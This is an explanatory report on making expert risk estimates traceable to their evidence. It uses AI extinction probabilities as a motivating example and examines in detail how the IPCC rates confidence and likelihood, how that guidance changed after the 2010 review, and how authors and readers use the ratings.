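# Documentation standards that make expert risk estimates traceable to their evidence

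## What a traceable risk estimate records

A risk estimate is a probability that someone assigns to a harmful event. For a common event, such as a car crash, anyone can recalculate the number by counting past cases. When an event is rare or has never happened, the number rests on expert judgment. Several fields have therefore adopted documentation standards, which require experts who publish a probability to also publish a record of the evidence and reasoning behind it. The usual argument for these standards starts from how officials use the numbers. The conservation scientists William Sutherland and Mark Burgman wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Cambridge, that "Policy makers use expert evidence as though it were data," and concluded that expert estimates need the same scrutiny as data.

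Many published probabilities come without any record of how they were reached. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Such figures are called P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes Hubinger's as a prime example. The post is better than many because it names an event (everyone dies) and a period (ten years), and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both in its headline. But a reader of the quoted words cannot tell whether the figure assumes that AI companies carry on as they are, what evidence Hubinger had in mind, whether the number came from a model or a general impression, or what discovery would bring it down to 2%.

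Even the stated parts of an estimate can change when others repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys humanity by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. The event being estimated can also change. Shendruk lists a 10–25% estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a probability of extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and notes that some speakers count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control as doom.

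### The fields of a full record

A full record has eight fields. The right-hand column shows an invented example in which a waterworks engineer estimates a 10% chance that a newly installed pump will fail in its first year.

| Field | What the author writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | What has to happen, and how much of it | The pump stops for more than an hour |
| Period | First and last day | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
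| Conditions | What the author takes for granted | The utility keeps its present maintenance schedule |
| Evidence | Sources the author consulted, and known sources the author left out | Logs for 40 pumps of the same model; not the maker's own tests, which the engineer could not get |
| Weighing | How much each piece of evidence counted, and why | All 40 pumps count equally, although eight run in colder water |
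| Derivation | The steps from the evidence to the number | 4 of the 40 failed in their first year, and 4/40 = 10% |
| Author and date | Who made the estimate, and when | The engineer's name; 5 December 2026 |
| Grounds for revision | What would change the number, and by how much | One more first-year failure in the logs would raise it to 12.5% |

The first two fields address the old complaint that many experts are too vague for anyone to hold them to account, a problem noted by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Harford gives the example of a warning that Ruritania's economy may soon face a currency crisis, with no definition of a crisis and no deadline. Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a date.

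A traceable risk estimate also records the conditions it depends on, which are easier to forget. Scribner cites a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% for 2025 to 2030, assuming business as usual. A reader who expects strict regulation in 2027 should not adopt that number, and can tell this only because the condition is recorded with it.

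The derivation need not be a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put P(doom) at 10–20% in August 2026 and told CNN, as Scribner reports, that people who offer such probabilities are giving their "gut feeling". "Gut feeling" is a usable entry for the derivation because readers can see from it that there are no steps to follow.

### Why a probability needs its evidence

Shendruk objects to more than missing documentation. The chance of rain, or of dying in a plane crash, comes from long records of weather and flights. Extinction has no such record, so Shendruk considers a P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks a better method would have no data to use.

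In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated statistical probability, the relative frequency of something in a population, from inductive probability, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. A juror who calls the defendant very probably innocent has no frequency to go by, but means that the trial evidence, together with general knowledge about people, strongly supports innocence. Estimates of AI catastrophe are also inductive probabilities, so they can be meaningful without a frequency, though they may not warrant a percentage. Carnap reports that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought numerical probabilities exist only in special cases such as games of chance, and that elsewhere people can at best judge one thing more probable than another. This view supports Shendruk's position on the percent sign. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys,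 however, thought every hypothesis could have a numerical probability.

Keynes and Carnap agreed that an inductive probability is relative to evidence. Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, compared it to distance. No place is "three miles distant" in itself, only three miles from somewhere, and calling a proposition probable makes as little sense without naming the knowledge behind the judgment. Later evidence does not make the earlier judgment false, just as a walker who has arrived was still three miles away at the start. This is one reason a record needs a date.

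A probability alone does not show what information it is based on or how much new evidence should change it. In Carnap's example, three observers estimate the probability that a die will land on the ace. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube and gives 1/6. The second knows that the die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which one, and also gives 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace and gives more than 1/6. The first and third observers disagree, though neither has made a mistake. The second observer has different information from the first despite giving the same probability, and a run of aces should change the second's estimate much more.

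Carnap's requirement of total evidence, from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), would have an author use all the relevant evidence they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, which concerns how people should apply inductive logic. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, writes it as P<sub>actual</sub>(H) = P(H | E), which means that the probability a person should give to hypothesis H is its probability given E, everything relevant that the person knows. For example, if rain falls on 20% of days in a region but follows 95% of barometer drops, the forecast after a drop should be 95%.

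Without the requirement to use all the available evidence, true premises can lead to incompatible answers. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) gives the example of Jones, whose probability of living another fifteen years is lower if we know only that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five than if we know only that he is between fifty and sixty. Together, the two facts put him between fifty-five and sixty, so the estimate should use the probability for that age range.

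In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why more evidence should be better if every probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered ten years later with a short proof, which Hosiasson had partly anticipated in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Good showed that a person who can look at new evidence for free before acting never expects to do worse by looking, and expects to do better whenever some possible result would change the choice. This is because choosing the best action for each result yields, on average, at least as much as taking the same action whatever the result.

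Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. At a 20% chance of rain, carrying it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average, so leaving it at home is better. If the barometer drops, the chance of rain is 95% and carrying the umbrella is worth 2.8 on average. If the barometer doesn't drop, the chance is 15% and leaving the umbrella at home is still better. For these chances to average 20%, the barometer must drop on one day in sixteen. Someone who always checks it therefore gains an average of 2.8/16, or about 0.18, a day, compared with 0 for someone who never checks.

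The proof assumes that looking for evidence takes no time or effort, but reading takes time, and every author stops somewhere. Suppes also objected that people forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and that if Jones were a friend, nobody could write down everything relevant they knew about him. A record therefore cannot contain an author's total evidence, but it can list the sources the author consulted and those the author knew about but did not consult, which is enough for an outsider to notice a gap.

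The evidence alone also doesn't determine the estimate. Carnap imagines drawing four balls, each black or white, from an urn. The first three are black, white and black, and the task is to estimate the probability that the fourth is black. One method initially treats all sixteen possible colour sequences as equally probable, and gives 1/2. Another initially treats the five possible totals of black balls (zero to four) as equally probable, divides each total's probability evenly among its sequences, and gives 3/5. Carnap preferred the second method because under the first, no observation ever changes the forecast. Two people who had seen the same three balls could still publish estimates of 50% and 60%, and only the entries for weighing and derivation would show why.

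Hubinger's figure lacks the information needed to explain why it differs from other forecasts. Harford compares it with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters with stated thresholds and dates. AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. A disaster that kills everyone also kills a billion, and ten years from September 2026 ends well before 2050, so Hubinger's event cannot be more probable than AIRO's. Yet Hubinger gives it more than 10%, so the two figures conflict unless one side assumed some unstated condition. Hubinger may know things that the AI forecasters do not, or both may have the same facts and weigh them differently. The first disagreement calls for sharing evidence and the second for arguing about method, but readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which is needed.

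### Four properties of an estimate

An estimate is *traceable* if a reader can follow the recorded steps from the evidence to the number. The engineer's 10% is traceable to four failures among forty pumps.

A risk estimate is *checkable* if the record lets an outsider find a mistake in the evidence, the assumptions or the arithmetic. Suppose an engineer estimates a failure risk of 4/40, or 10%, and publishes the logs. A colleague reads them and finds that one of the four "failures" was a power cut, so the figure drops to 3/40, or 7.5%. If the logs had stayed private, the colleague could have followed the division but not found the error.

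Two estimates are *comparable* if they concern the same event, period and conditions, or if a reader can use their records to correct for the differences. A second engineer gives the same pump a 19% chance of failing in 2027 or 2028. A 10% risk in each year gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% over two years, so this estimate agrees with the first engineer's.

An *accurate* estimate matches what happens, and establishing this for probabilities usually takes many cases. If the maker had quietly switched to a cheaper seal, twelve of the next forty pumps might fail in their first year. The engineer's estimate would then be too low by a factor of three, even though it was traceable, checkable and comparable, while a guess of 30% with no stated evidence would be accurate.

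Estimates about pumps can eventually be checked against what happens. Harford observes that setting a deadline and waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for human extinction. AIRO partly addresses this problem by also forecasting smaller losses, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about the larger ones. Outsiders can judge little about the extinction estimate itself beyond the first three properties.

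### Likelihood, confidence and elicitation

A *likelihood* is the probability that an event occurs or that a quantity lies in a given range. Authors state it as a number or as a word, such as "likely", that their organisation has tied to a numerical band. They separately report a *confidence rating*, which grades in words how well founded a judgment is. Someone might give 50% both to heads on a coin they have tossed thousands of times and to victory for one of two boxers they have never heard of, but their confidence should be high for the coin and low for the boxer. Authors sometimes understand these grades differently. A 2007 directive required US intelligence analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis but did not define the levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies then used the term inconsistently.

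An *evidence rating* grades only the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, for example as limited, medium or robust.

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts where data are scarce. Cooke (2007) calls it structured expert judgment and describes it as an attempt to consult experts under transparent rules, so that their judgments can serve as scientific data. Research Outreach lists Roger Cooke's four principles for such methods: scrutability (or accountability), neutrality, fairness and empirical quality control. Scrutability is close to what this report means by checkable. Empirical quality control concerns accuracy, and documentation cannot replace it.

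Several fields have separately developed conventions for recording estimates. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, write a *traceable account*, the chapter text that explains how they judged the evidence and agreement behind a finding. Environmental scientists have NUSAP, a notation that includes a *pedigree matrix*, a table for scoring how someone produced a number. US intelligence analysts follow rules about sources and uncertainty. Organisers of expert elicitations often hand out an *evidence dossier*, a common body of evidence, before they ask for any probabilities, and some forecasting tournaments collect *rationales*, the forecasters' written reasons. The same questions apply to each convention: what must authors record, who checks the record, and what have tests of the practice found? The answers determine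 whether any of these conventions could make a figure like Hubinger's checkable, or comparable with anyone else's.

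## The IPCC's rules before and after the 2010 review

The IPCC publishes an assessment of climate research about every seven years, in three volumes. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to limit climate change. Each volume has a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The summary has little room for evidence, so its readers see a finding with a short rating, such as "high confidence", and have to look in the chapters for the evidence behind it.

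Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider (2000) wrote the first common guidance on uncertainty ratings for the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001. They gave authors a list of terms with fixed meanings and urged them to write a traceable account for each major finding. Authors who assigned a probability also had to state its basis. But each chapter team interpreted the guidance in its own way, and the Working Groups used the terms differently.

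### Three Working Groups, three scales

IPCC (2005) tried to fix this with four pages of new guidance for the fourth assessment. Authors had to give a traceable account of how they had reached their uncertainty and confidence estimates. They also had to make their findings quantitative and give explicit time frames as far as possible, and could not trivialise a statement just to raise confidence in it.

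Authors could choose from three scales. The level-of-understanding scale combined the amount of evidence (from limited to much) with the agreement among experts (from low to high). The confidence scale rated the chance that a statement, model or analysis was correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10, and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The likelihood scale gave the probability of a well-defined outcome, so that "likely", for example, meant more than 66%.

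In the 2007 report, Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood, Working Group II mainly on confidence, and Working Group III used only the level of understanding, so readers had no common measure for all three volumes. The groups had some good reasons to differ. Working Group I deals largely with things scientists can measure. Working Group III depends on economic models that make different assumptions about technology and human behaviour, and if ten models give ten different costs, the spread is not a probability range.

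### What the review found

In early 2010, errors in the IPCC's 2007 report came to light, including a wrong melting rate for Himalayan glaciers. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, for an independent review, which a committee of twelve experts produced. *Climate change assessments* (2010) called the IPCC's process successful overall but found that IPCC authors did not always follow the guidance on uncertainty.

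Working Group II's summary was the worst case, with 71 conclusions about future impacts, many of which specified no period or climate scenario. One conclusion, stated with high confidence, was that Central and Eastern Europe would have more heatwave deaths and illness, lower forest productivity and more peatland fires, but it gave no date. The Council remarked that a statement this imprecise could well have an 80% chance of being true under some set of circumstances. Authors who are allowed to word findings this loosely can reach "very high confidence" by making a finding impossible to refute.

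In the best-known example, the summary stated that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", and rated the whole passage "high confidence". Under the 2005 scale, that meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

The rating was based on a small number of unpublished studies, which did not justify it. Under the 2005 guidance, the confidence scale was meant mainly for findings with high agreement and much evidence. The InterAcademy Council thought the level-of-understanding scale would have shown readers how weak the evidence was.

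The wording was also a problem because "up to 50%" covers any fall from zero to half, so the sentence would be true even if yields dropped by 3%. The Council noted in a footnote that the phrase arguably makes the conclusion certain to be true. Understanding Uncertainty's *Handling uncertainty about climate change*, a commentary from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, called the statement "fairly vacuous". The passage gives a year but does not specify the countries, the starting level, the climate scenario or how farmers adapt.

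These two criticisms are compatible because they apply to different readings of the sentence. Taken literally, it needs almost no evidence. But many readers will take it as a warning that African harvests could halve, and the evidence for that was thin. The Council's own conclusions describe it as a statement about agricultural yields "in Africa", leaving out "some countries" and "rain-fed". A checkable version might have given a 20% chance that, under a named climate scenario, a named country's average maize yield for 2016–2020 would be at least 30% below its average for 1996–2000. These figures are invented, but an outsider could have compared such a forecast with the harvest records in 2021.

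The Council also could not tell whose judgments the ratings in the 2007 report reflected, or how authors had reached those judgments. The IPCC had been asking for traceable accounts for a decade by then, so a written requirement had not been enough to produce them.

### Six recommendations and the answers

The Council made six recommendations on uncertainty. According to the IPCC's *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010), governments agreed with all six that October and asked for an explanation of how the new guidance would meet each one. The Working Group co-chairs answered in two annexes, the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. (AR4 and AR5 are the fourth and fifth assessment reports.)

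| What the Council recommended | How the co-chairs answered |
|---|---|
| Every Working Group should use the level-of-understanding scale in its summaries, and may add probabilities | Authors must evaluate evidence and agreement for every key finding, then choose among similar summary terms, a confidence level and a likelihood |
| Lead authors should give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings | Authors must write one in the chapter for every key finding |
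| Authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and state their basis | Authors should give a probability only when confidence is high or very high |
| Authors should not use the confidence scale to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes | Confidence levels no longer have numbers |
| Authors should state likelihoods in numbers as well as words | The fifth assessment will show the number behind each word more often, and authors should give more precise figures where possible |
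| Authors should use formal expert elicitation for key results where practical | The guidance encourages elicitation where appropriate |

In some of these answers, the IPCC did less than the Council wanted. Authors could still write "high confidence" in a summary without indicating how much evidence there was. They could also still write "likely" with no number beside it, although the Council had cited studies in which people understood such words very differently even with the scale in front of them. Elicitation remained optional. The Council had wanted more of it because informal attempts at consensus often give too little weight to extreme outcomes.

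The IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence scale, so readers can no longer take "high confidence" to mean an 80% chance that a statement is true. Authors can still apply the term to vague statements, which was the other part of the African yields problem. The new guidance warns against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", but it dropped the 2005 instruction to give explicit time frames.

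### How authors choose a rating

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the new rules in four pages. A team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work point the same way. Agreement means how far the scientific community concurs, not only the team itself. It can be low even when results are consistent, for example when a few poor studies all give the same result and most scientists remain unconvinced.

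The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and the team's position in the grid determines what it may publish:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
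| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

Where neither confidence nor a probability is possible, the team publishes the two ratings themselves, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".

The team then chooses a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence generally rises towards the top right of the grid, but there is no formula, and two teams that place their findings in the same cell may choose different levels. Teams should report low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and must explain why they are reporting it.

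If the team can also quantify the uncertainty, it may use one of seven likelihood terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the bands overlap. A probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", so a reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether the probability is 70% or 95%. Authors may also use three extra terms from the 2007 report: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). As the Council had pointed out, a probability of 55% is then both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give an exact range or a full probability distribution when they have enough information.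 They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

Six criteria, A to F, help authors decide how precise to be. The 2005 guidance included an earlier version, partly adapted from a proposal by Milind Kandlikar, James Risbey and Suraje Dessai. The last column below applies the criteria to an invented forecast of maize yields in one region.

| | What the authors can determine | What they publish | Invented example |
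|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very little, because the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement ratings, without confidence | Yields may rise or fall, depending on rainfall |
| B | The direction of change | Confidence, if possible | Yields will fall |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | The fall will be closer to 10% than to 1% |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range, if possible; otherwise confidence | Yields will probably fall by 10–30% |
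| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood or probability | There is a 70% chance of a fall of more than 15% |
| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles | The median fall is 18%, with a 5% chance of less than 8% and a 5% chance of more than 33% |

Authors should pick the most informative form the evidence can support. If Working Group II had followed these criteria in 2007, its handful of unpublished studies on African yields might have supported B, a statement that yields would fall, but hardly the 50% figure.

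### Two rules about confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This reversed the 2005 rule but kept the same five terms. "High confidence" means about 8 chances in 10 in the 2007 report but has no number in later reports, so anyone comparing findings across the two periods has to know about the change.

The other rule is that authors should give a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high. They may then omit the confidence level, so readers who see "very likely" on its own should assume that the authors also had at least high confidence in the finding. The co-chairs state the rule without exceptions in their annex, but the note is a little looser. Under the note, authors may omit the confidence level only when it is high or very high, so they can still give a probability with lower confidence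 if they say so.

The second rule matters most for rare disasters. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and to quantify them when possible, but these outcomes often have the weakest evidence. If a panel on AI followed the same rules and rated the evidence about human extinction as limited and the agreement as low, it would publish those two ratings without a percentage, so Hubinger's ">10%" could not appear in its report. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a probability and a confidence rating can sensibly be kept apart.

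### What goes into the traceable account

Whatever rating they choose, authors must write a traceable account in the chapter. In the 2010 note, this account covers the team's evaluation of evidence and agreement, whereas in the 2005 guidance it covered the steps leading to the estimate. It "may include" the standards of evidence, how authors combined different lines of evidence, and their assumptions. Authors who give a numerical range must also explain its basis, and those who give a full distribution must explain the method that produced it. For any of the three most precise forms (D to F), authors must state their assumptions.

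Of the eight fields in a full record, the account covers the evidence and its weighing well, and for numerical findings also the derivation and the conditions. Authors do not have to say what would change their minds. The note also leaves open the Council's question about whose judgments the ratings reflect. It suggests that each author write down a private assessment before the group discussion, to keep the group from converging too early, but it does not suggest publishing these assessments. Readers therefore see only the team's view and cannot tell whether its members agreed from the start or compromised.

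According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a workshop on assessment methods, authors must answer every comment from external reviewers on the drafts, either accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it. The IPCC publishes all the comments and answers once governments have accepted the report. Review Editors oversee this process for each chapter and also help keep the use of the ratings consistent.

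### One finding from evidence to wording

A projection in Working Group I's 2007 report shows how far a reader can follow such a record. It estimates how much the Earth's surface would warm by the end of the century under a given emissions scenario.

The IPCC authors had several kinds of evidence: a coordinated comparison of large climate models, experiments that varied the physics within single models, runs of simpler models, and simulations that included the carbon cycle. They used standard statistical methods to calculate a range of warming from each kind. But the ranges differed in origin and quality, and no formal procedure existed for merging them, so the authors used expert judgment to set a single range, from 40% below to 60% above the average of the large models. They made the upper side wider because the carbon cycle simulations showed that warming tends to reinforce itself.

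The published finding was that warming is "likely" to fall within this range, meaning with a probability of more than 66%. If the large models average 4°C for a scenario, the range is 2.4–6.4°C, and there may be up to a one-in-three chance that actual warming falls outside it.

This sentence was written under the 2005 guidance, but the 2010 criteria could lead to the same wording. Several independent kinds of modelling support the finding, so a team could rate the evidence as robust. If it also rated the agreement as high, it could have high confidence, give a range under criterion D and call it "likely" without printing the confidence level. Under either guidance, an outsider can check the range from each kind of model and repeat the final multiplication. The 40% and 60% are harder to check. The chapter explains why the upper figure is larger, but no calculation leads to exactly those two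 numbers, so the record can show only where judgment was used.

### The sixth and seventh assessments

The IPCC decided not to revise the guidance before the sixth assessment, so the 2010 note still applied. It seems to apply to the seventh assessment, now in progress, as well. The IPCC briefing paper from February 2026 still cites the note as the guidance on confidence, though the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed the paper.

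The paper suggests adding to the rules with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating a body of evidence, which it describes as complementary to the 2010 note and a possible source of more detailed instructions. GRADE users typically consider the risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, how directly the studies bear on the question, imprecision, and whether some results went unpublished. Understanding Uncertainty had already recommended GRADE to the IPCC in its comment on the Council's review. In the version quoted there, evidence is of high quality when further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and of low quality when further research is likely to change the estimate itself. Adopting such definitions would show readers how firmly the authors expect a finding to stand, which is one thing the traceable account now lacks.

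The briefing paper also allows only human authors, not AI systems, to assign the ratings, partly because the ratings draw on "expert knowledge that may not yet be published". If a rating depends on an author's unpublished knowledge, a reader cannot trace it to its source unless the author describes that knowledge in the traceable account.

IPCC (2026) said in its workshop notice that the results would guide authors working on the next assessment, so additions may still come. They would have to come soon to affect Working Group I, whose first draft has already been through expert review. One chapter alone drew more than 4,000 comments, according to *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026), an account of the authors' meeting in Tanzania in November 2026. The publication date is still undecided. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4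 December that governments had agreed to fund another year of work but had again put off a decision on the timetable.

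## How IPCC authors and readers use the ratings

The 2010 guidance gave all three Working Groups the same terms, but these help readers only if authors mean the same things by them. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) tested whether authors do, using an online survey of experts contributing to the sixth assessment and its special reports. They sent invitations in 2018, and 346 people opened the survey. Respondents could skip questions, and almost half did not give their discipline.

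Of the physical scientists who answered, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers. The gap in use was wider, with 81% of physical scientists following the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Some respondents thought the terms did not suit their fields. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

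Kause and colleagues then asked each expert for the lower and upper ends of the probability range they thought "likely" and "very unlikely" conveyed, with each term paired with high and with medium confidence. The experts answered once for the terms alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports, for a total of eight questions.

| Wording | Official band | Experts' ranges that fell inside the band |
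|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The scoring was strict and counted a range of 60–85% for "likely" as a miss. Even so, 29% of the 111 experts who named a single discipline got all eight questions wrong.

The difference between high and medium confidence matters more than the overall score. The official bands are the same for both, but when the experts saw "medium confidence", they widened their range and moved both ends towards 50%. They seem to have treated weak evidence as a reason to discount the probability. If an IPCC author had already allowed for weak evidence by choosing "likely" over "very likely", a reader who discounts the probability again counts the weak evidence twice.

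### From evidence and agreement to confidence

A common complaint is that the guidance does not explain how to combine an evidence rating and an agreement rating into one confidence level. Kause and colleagues showed the experts seven of the nine possible combinations and asked which confidence level they would assign to each. On average, the experts assigned more confidence when evidence was better and agreement was higher, as the guidance intends, and gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement.

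They could also decline to give a confidence level, but only 12% did so for limited evidence with low agreement, the one combination where the guidance rules out a confidence level. A panel that rated the evidence on AI extinction as limited, with low agreement, would therefore need more than a written rule to keep a confidence level out of its report.

IPCC authors who worked on the two special reports of 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice, described in interviews how they chose confidence levels. Most used the grid as a conversion table, in which "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes medium confidence. Two thought a confidence level added something, because it meant the authors were personally vouching for the finding and not only describing the literature. Some converted every pair of ratings that had an obvious equivalent confidence level and left the other pairs as they were.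 Others kept the pairs in the chapter and converted them only for the summary.

"Medium confidence" can describe a few studies that everyone accepts, or a larger literature of moderate quality that experts partly disagree about. One good new study could overturn the first kind of finding but would probably change little about the second. A reader who sees only the confidence level cannot tell which kind it describes. One of Kause's respondents refused to use confidence levels for a similar reason, writing that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

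The usual reply is that the IPCC left this open on purpose. It expected each Working Group to add more specific guidance, and in its diagram of the method for the sixth assessment, it let authors present any of the three kinds of rating. This flexibility makes sense because evidence about melting glaciers has little in common with evidence about how households respond to a carbon tax, and one formula for both would look more exact than it is. Authors using a formula would also still have to judge what counts as robust evidence.

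This reply justifies letting authors choose their own route to a rating, but not leaving that route out of the record. Because there is no common formula, readers can learn how a team reached "medium confidence" only from the traceable account in the chapter. A team could choose its own conversion rule and still print it. Katharine Mach and colleagues, several of whom had held posts in the IPCC, proposed a larger change in 2017. According to Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, the proposal would replace the confidence scale with five unranked categories: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. The "divergent" category would separate findings on which experts disagree from little-studied findings.

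### Which ratings reach the summaries

IPCC authors print their rating terms in italics, which makes them easy to count. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found 3,191 in Working Group I's 2013 report, of which 62% were confidence levels and 38% were likelihood terms. Most fell in the middle of the scales. In the report's summary, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues consider this too cautious, a criticism discussed in a later section.

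Molina and Abadal (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*. They graded 837 statements in summaries from four assessments, and the share with high or very high certainty rose from 33% in 1995 to 70% in 2014.

The two results differ partly because they cover different documents and partly because the researchers graded the same words differently. Molina and Abadal counted "likely", and even "more likely than not", as high certainty, while Herrando-Pérez and colleagues put "likely" third on a scale of six. Molina and Abadal also graded "very unlikely" as very low certainty, although giving an event less than a 10% chance is as strong a claim as giving it more than 90%. Since IPCC authors had no official terms in 1995, Molina and Abadal had to grade ordinary phrases such as "several models indicate". Certainty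 may well have risen over those two decades, but Molina and Abadal's count is weak evidence of how much.

The Working Groups still differ in how often they use likelihood terms. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly 2022) reports that Mach and colleagues compared the fourth and fifth assessments and found that authors used all three kinds of rating more often in the fifth. Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other two groups in both assessments. The same preference appears within the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, where one chapter had 42% of the report's authors with a Working Group I background and 71% of its likelihood terms.

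In the summaries of the three special reports of 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of all rating terms. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement, which the chapters still used, had almost disappeared from the summaries, at 0%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms. The InterAcademy Council had recommended the opposite.

Low-confidence findings also tend to stay in the chapters and out of the summary. *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security* (Scartozzi, 2022) found a strong bias towards medium and high confidence in Working Group II's reporting on that subject, and called the shortage of low-confidence findings somewhat problematic. IPCC authors who worked on the 2019 reports explained that summaries are short and that governments ask why they should read about things scientists don't know. Leaving these findings out is reasonable for most purposes, but a reader looking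 for poorly understood disasters will find fewer of them in the summary than in the chapters.

Authors often merge several chapter findings into one broader statement for the summary and give it a new rating. A reader who follows the reference back may find two or three narrower claims with different ratings and have to guess how the authors combined them.

Some governments argue about the rating words when they meet to approve the summary. O'Reilly describes the online session that approved Working Group I's summary in the summer of 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans have warmed the climate system. The delegates kept the word but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia also objected to "dominant" because it is not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain",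 and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability can hide the difference for a while, which is the kind of reason a traceable account should contain. O'Reilly suggests that authors now attach more ratings partly because they expect such questions.

### One finding from the sixth assessment

All these counts concern the ratings, not the accounts behind them. A headline finding from Working Group I's 2021 summary illustrates how far an account helps readers trace a rating to its evidence. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reprints the finding from the IPCC's illustration of its method. It concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The likely range is 2.5–4°C, with high confidence.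 The very likely range runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence.

A reader can tell from this sentence alone that the authors put at least a 66% chance on 2.5–4°C and at least a 90% chance on 2–5°C. The summary attributes the estimate to "multiple lines of evidence" and refers the reader to the chapter on the Earth's energy budget.

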